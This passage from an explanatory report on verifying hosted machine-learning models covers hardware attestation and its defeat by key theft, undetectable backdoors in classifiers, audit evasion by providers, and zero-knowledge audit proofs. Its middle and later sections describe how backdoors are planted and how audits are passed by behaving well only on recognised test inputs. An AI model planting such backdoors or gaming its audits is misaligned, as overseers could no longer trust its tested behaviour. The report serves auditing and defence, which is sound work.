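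The manufacturer and the platform may be the same company. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gave Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. On its original servers, Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the service. Attestation protects users well against a rogue administrator or a burglar, but less well against a decision by Apple.

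Apple has brought in outsiders to reduce this problem. An unaffiliated observer monitors the checks on new servers. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of the system that prepares these servers for use. The examination covers the year to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. Users still depend on Apple and its auditors for this part of the evidence, since they can't repeat the inspection.

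A platform may also offer to check the hardware's report for its customers. Google Cloud runs an attestation service that issues signed tokens, which a customer can validate offline with a root certificate. This is convenient, but the customer then relies on a verifier that the platform runs. A clinic that suspects the platform would do better to check the processor manufacturers' signatures directly.

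#### Reading the program and identifying the weights

A measurement means little to the public unless someone outside the company has examined the software it identifies. Publishing source code helps only if outsiders can turn that code into a program with the same measurement. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple publishes only part of the source and that researchers can't reproduce the finished programs from it. Researchers can still study the finished programs, but this takes much longer than reading source code and makes it easier to overlook something.

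NVIDIA's technology is also hard to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists proprietary components, undocumented functions and complicated exchanges between the CPU and GPU among the obstacles for security researchers. Customers can turn the protection on without changing their programs, but they would struggle to find out exactly how it works.

For an open model, anyone can download the weights, calculate their hash and compare it with the attested value. If the platform has rounded the weights, the customer also needs a record of how to repeat the rounding. Customers can then verify for themselves that a protected service loaded the advertised model.

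If a model is closed, outsiders can use the hash only to check whether the file has changed since they last looked. The developer, or an auditor who has seen the weights, must vouch that the hash belongs to the licensed model, as with the commitment behind a cryptographic proof.

### The platform owns the machine

In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this kind of protection. The most far-reaching attack, TEE.fail, extracted secret keys from protected environments on recent Intel and AMD processors, including the attestation keys of Intel machines. It worked with cheap off-the-shelf electronics, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors, which relies on the protected environment on the main processor.

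A stolen attestation key is more useful to a dishonest platform than access to one protected program. Whoever holds the key can sign a report with any measurement, including the published one. The platform could therefore run a compressed classifier on an ordinary machine, generate its own key pair for signing answers, and put the public key in a forged report. The report would contain the clinic's random number and its certificates would lead back to the manufacturer, so all of the clinic's checks would pass.

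Parno and colleagues' definition of public verifiability lets the cheater know everything the checker knows. Attestation meets that condition, but it also depends on a secret that the checker never sees, stored on a chip in the platform's own building. A proof system like Solberg's has no such secret for the platform to steal.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access, and SC Media reports that neither company planned to issue a fix. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers had extended their earlier work to more processors, including several generations of Intel's current Xeon server line.

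This is a reasonable position for a hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or other customers. It is much less helpful to a client who suspects the company that owns the machines. Sellers don't always make this distinction clear. Asad and Grunseid list people with physical access among those who could read an unprotected model, and state that this technology "closes this gap". Their study does not cover whether the protection withstands a given attacker.

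Apple guards against physical attacks by photographing its servers' components at high resolution before sealing the servers, fitting a tamper switch, and checking the machines again when they reach the data centre. It also routes requests so that an attacker who controls one server can't direct a chosen person's data to it. But this routing does little to prevent model substitution, because a platform that wants to save money can send any user's requests to a cheaper model.

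The protection can also fail without anyone touching the machine. In August 2026 Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in the firmware of Intel's TDX, the technology behind many of these environments, and said that work on a fix was under way. A client can refuse reports from outdated firmware once the manufacturer has published a fix. A manufacturer can also withdraw the certificate for a stolen key, but only if it learns of the theft, and a platform that had extracted a key from its own server would have no reason to report it.

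Attestation is most useful when the party with a motive to cheat doesn't control the hardware. It can protect the clinic from a dishonest broker, or from a small company that runs its service on a large cloud provider's machines. The cloud provider gains little from helping its tenant cheat and would risk its reputation by doing so. An anonymous reseller with its own servers could present the same kind of report, signed with a genuine key, but the clinic would have much less reason to believe it.

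## What does a passed check leave unproved?

Checks on the file, the service and the answers all compare the hosted classifier with the one the developer supplied, so they will still pass if the developer planted a backdoor before supplying it.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is sometimes infeasible to find a backdoor in a classifier, whether by testing the classifier or by having an expert inspect its weights. In the paper's definition, whoever holds the backdoor's secret key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, a bank might pay an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company could then charge applicants to learn which few digits to change to get a loan. If the clinic's classifier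 had such a backdoor, someone with the key could alter an urgent scan slightly and get the answer "not urgent".

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues give three constructions:

| How the developer plants the backdoor | Models | Who can't detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a program that checks digital signatures | Any classifier | Anyone with black-box access | One-way functions exist |
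| Tampers with random weights in a network that uses cosines | One hidden layer, with a random first layer | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Tampers with random weights in a ReLU network | One hidden layer, with a random first layer | The same | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

In the signature construction, the added program treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the classifier's answer. An ordinary scan has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and nobody can make one without the developer's private key, so the clinic could test millions of scans without triggering the backdoor. An expert who read the network's code might notice the signature checker but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

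The cosine backdoor also stays hidden when someone inspects the weights. An honest developer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer, while a dishonest one draws the first layer's weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every value in the hidden layer, which reverses the answer. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can work out the key.

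A dishonest developer can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof of correct training would still pass unless it also covered the source of those numbers. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

These white-box results cover networks much simpler than a modern image classifier. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to networks that a developer has deliberately made unreadable.

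Backdoors planted by *poisoning*, which means adding training examples with chosen labels, can be easier to uncover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels, a defender with the weights can reconstruct the trigger rule. The defender needs only as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because repeating the attacker's training on them teaches a new model the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the clinic would first have to obtain examples of the trigger, and a dishonest developer can avoid this kind of reconstruction by tampering with the random numbers or the weights.

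### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can sometimes remove an undetectable backdoor, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method grew out of an older technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but give wrong answers for 15% of inputs. A user who doesn't trust it with 20 + 30 can pick a random number, say 47, and request 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The answers are 67 and 83, and adding those with the program gives 50. All three answers are right at least about 55% of the time, so repeating this with many random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct sum. A fault planted in 20 + 30 does no harm, because the user never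 requests that sum.

The same trick works for a classifier only if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. The 2024 proofs cover answers close to a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, including shallow decision trees. The urgency of a chest scan is unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to several copies of the scan and averaging the answers as another defence. This works against triggers much smaller than the noise, but a developer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. The developer could also corrupt the answers for every scan close to a chosen one, so that averaging over those scans still gives the wrong answer.

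### The developer can change the reference

Public verification restrains the developer less than the platform and the broker, because the developer decides which model counts as the right one. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, if the developer gave the platform and the verification server the same inferior model, every test image would get its expected label and the check would pass.

The developer can also replace a good model after it passes the check. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The study made 248,400 requests in three rounds over 13 months. By the second round, a year after the first, providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn another from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the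 same identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

The earlier audit was still right about the direction of the bias, since every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities. But its measurement of the size of the bias no longer applied to the models on offer. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, while the providers Facchini studied promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases where Facchini could check a promised notice period, the provider had not kept to it.

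*Versioned commitments* would make such changes visible. For each version, the developer would publish a signed entry in a public log with a commitment to the weights and hashes of the prompt template and serving software. Each answer would include its version, and the clinic's contract would list the accepted versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a similar record for a public agency, which would log the approved model, scoring rules and prompt before evaluating any applications. The agency couldn't then redefine the correct set-up after seeing the results. Facchini also recommends a version record for every response and a new audit whenever the model changes.

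A log entry proves that the developer changed the model, but not that the change was harmless, because a developer can openly commit to a backdoored version. Someone must also decide which updates, including those that leave the weights unchanged, need a new audit.

### Behaving well only for the auditor

A pass applies only to the requests the auditor sent and the time it sent them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeated those searches itself and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found.

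A provider that recognises an audit can pass it by changing very few answers. Suppose a regulator compares how often a classifier approves people from two groups, using 200 people from each. Changing one answer moves the difference between the approval rates by 0.005, so a provider that exceeds the permitted difference by 0.01 can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. If the regulator secretly knows the service's usual answers for 20 of the people, it has about a 10% chance of noticing a change.

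Godinot and colleagues make this harder by having the provider answer a much larger set of questions and commit to its answers in advance. The regulator then retrieves the answers it wants through a cryptographic method that hides which ones it chose. The provider has to alter many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the regulator more likely to catch it. The method needs the provider's cooperation, but a regulator can require that.

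Timing matters for ordinary comparison tests too. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) recommends collecting reference answers in the same minute as the answers under test, and repeating the audit if the provider updates its model partway through. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that comparing a service's outputs with a reference model's, or with its own past outputs, cannot verify billing.

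### Copying and false accusations

Openness gives dishonest clients more information they can use to copy a model. From an image near a decision boundary, published with its correct label, a copier can learn roughly where that boundary lies. As with detailed answers, the risk of copying gives developers a legitimate reason to limit access, but they can also use it as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

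A client can falsely accuse an honest service without inventing any answers. If a test wrongly fails an honest service 5% of the time, a client who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure, and can report only that one. *Contagious Fingerprints* recommends deciding the length of the audit and how to combine its results before the audit starts. The client could publish a commitment to this plan so that a judge could later confirm the client followed it.

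An honest accuser can also be wrong. *Contagious Fingerprints* found that using reference answers from fresh conversations makes some tests unfair to honest resellers. Using official answers to similar conversation histories corrects this. The paper also advises auditors to keep their scoring method private, which makes evasion harder but gives an accused reseller less chance to challenge the result.

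### Evidence for a dispute

A judge can recheck a public proof like that of Parno and colleagues, but most other evidence leaves more to take on trust:

| Evidence | What a third party can establish | What remains open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature on a file | Who signed which file | Which model answered the client |
| Public proof, with a signed request and reply | That the committed model gave this answer | Whether the commitment belongs to the advertised model |
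| Attested answer, signed by the program | Which program and weights the hardware reported | Whether the platform stole the hardware key |
| Signed answer, recomputed from open weights | Whether the answer fits the promised model | Small differences within the rounding allowance |
| Statistical test of many signed answers | Whether the service differed from a reference, with a known error rate | Whether the contract allowed the difference |
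| Secret test inputs | Little, unless the client committed to them earlier and a trusted party confirms the expected answers | Whether the secret leaked before the test |
| Record of a live proof | Nothing by itself | Whether the client wrote both sides |

For a closed model, the clinic would need signed replies and either a public proof or an attestation to show a judge which model gave a particular answer. A statistical test may still justify an investigation or a change of supplier.

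### Proving a property of a secret model

Zero-knowledge proofs can also at least partly address the quality claim. The developer commits to a model and proves that it has some property, such as a certain accuracy on test data, without revealing the weights. Clients and regulators then learn something about the reference model itself.

A developer who sees the test data before committing to a model can build one that passes the audit but performs badly on new data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. The developer trains a decision tree on the test cases with their correct answers, and on slightly altered copies of each case with wrong answers. In one experiment, the resulting model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The proof was valid because the model did get the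 audit cases right. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

They recommend this order instead:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random.
3. The developer proves how many the committed model gets right.

With $n$ test cases and a margin of $\delta$, the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $\delta$ with probability at most

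$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is less than one in 1,000. If a developer claims an error rate of at most 5%, the auditor can accept up to 7% on the test. A pass then shows, with high confidence, that the true rate is at most 9%. The auditor needs new cases for each audit because the developer learns the old ones.

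*zkLLMPoT* applies this order to language models. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, how differently it treats two groups or how it scores on a safety test. For 512 tokens, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. At 41 seconds each, proving 10,000 test cases separately would take almost five days on one processor. The paper warns against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

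#### Fairness without test data

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to prove thousands of answers by calculating an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and a few statistics about the population, such as the average values for each group. The system produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. Clients could later check that each decision came from the same committed model.

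The upper limit is too loose to show that a model is fair. The difference between two groups' approval rates cannot exceed 1, but the proved limits for the neural networks in the accuracy tests ranged from about 10 to 2,022. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the limits as scores for comparing similar models. Even these comparisons can be misleading, since on one set of income data, a network with a measured difference of 0.095 scored 57 and one with a difference of 0.007 scored 55.

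#### Robustness around one input

A third kind of proof covers small changes to a single input. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, a system that proves that no change below a set size would alter the model's answer for that input. Anyone can check the proof. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, generating the proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds.

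Such a proof would rule out a small backdoor trigger in the scan it covers. If someone had made a tiny change to an urgent scan so that the model labelled it "not urgent", undoing the change would reverse the answer, so the scan would fail the robustness test. At five minutes each, proofs for 1,000 scans a month would take about three and a half days of computing.

However, the 2022 result on undetectable backdoors limits what such methods can certify. A sound method can't certify the backdoored networks in that result, because a small change to any input can flip the answer. If an efficient method could certify the honest networks, it would reveal which networks had backdoors, which the proof rules out. So no efficient method can certify even honest networks of those types against changes as large as the trigger.

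### Is the audited model the one in service?

An audit is of little use to customers if the provider can pass it with one model and serve another. Luck and colleagues therefore have the auditor approve a particular commitment, and the provider then proves that each answer came from the committed model. In the clinic's case, a regulator could test the committed classifier, and the clinic could check every diagnosis against the same commitment. If the provider proves only that the model passed the audit, customers have to trust that it still uses the approved model.

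Attested hardware can make the same connection with less computation. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protected machine runs the audit and signs a record of the model's hash, the test and the result. When a customer later sends a request, the machine signs another record that links the model and its audit result to the request and the answer. If the answer reveals a problem that the audit missed, the customer can show this record to a regulator as evidence.

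*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the weights are secret but the server's code is open source. The customer checks the code, the server reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, and a certificate links that hash to a test score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that such hardware could keep the test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to behave well only on those questions.

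These schemes rely on the hardware's protection, which a platform may be able to defeat on its own machines. They also link a score only to the weights that were tested, so the auditor has to test again when the developer releases a new version.
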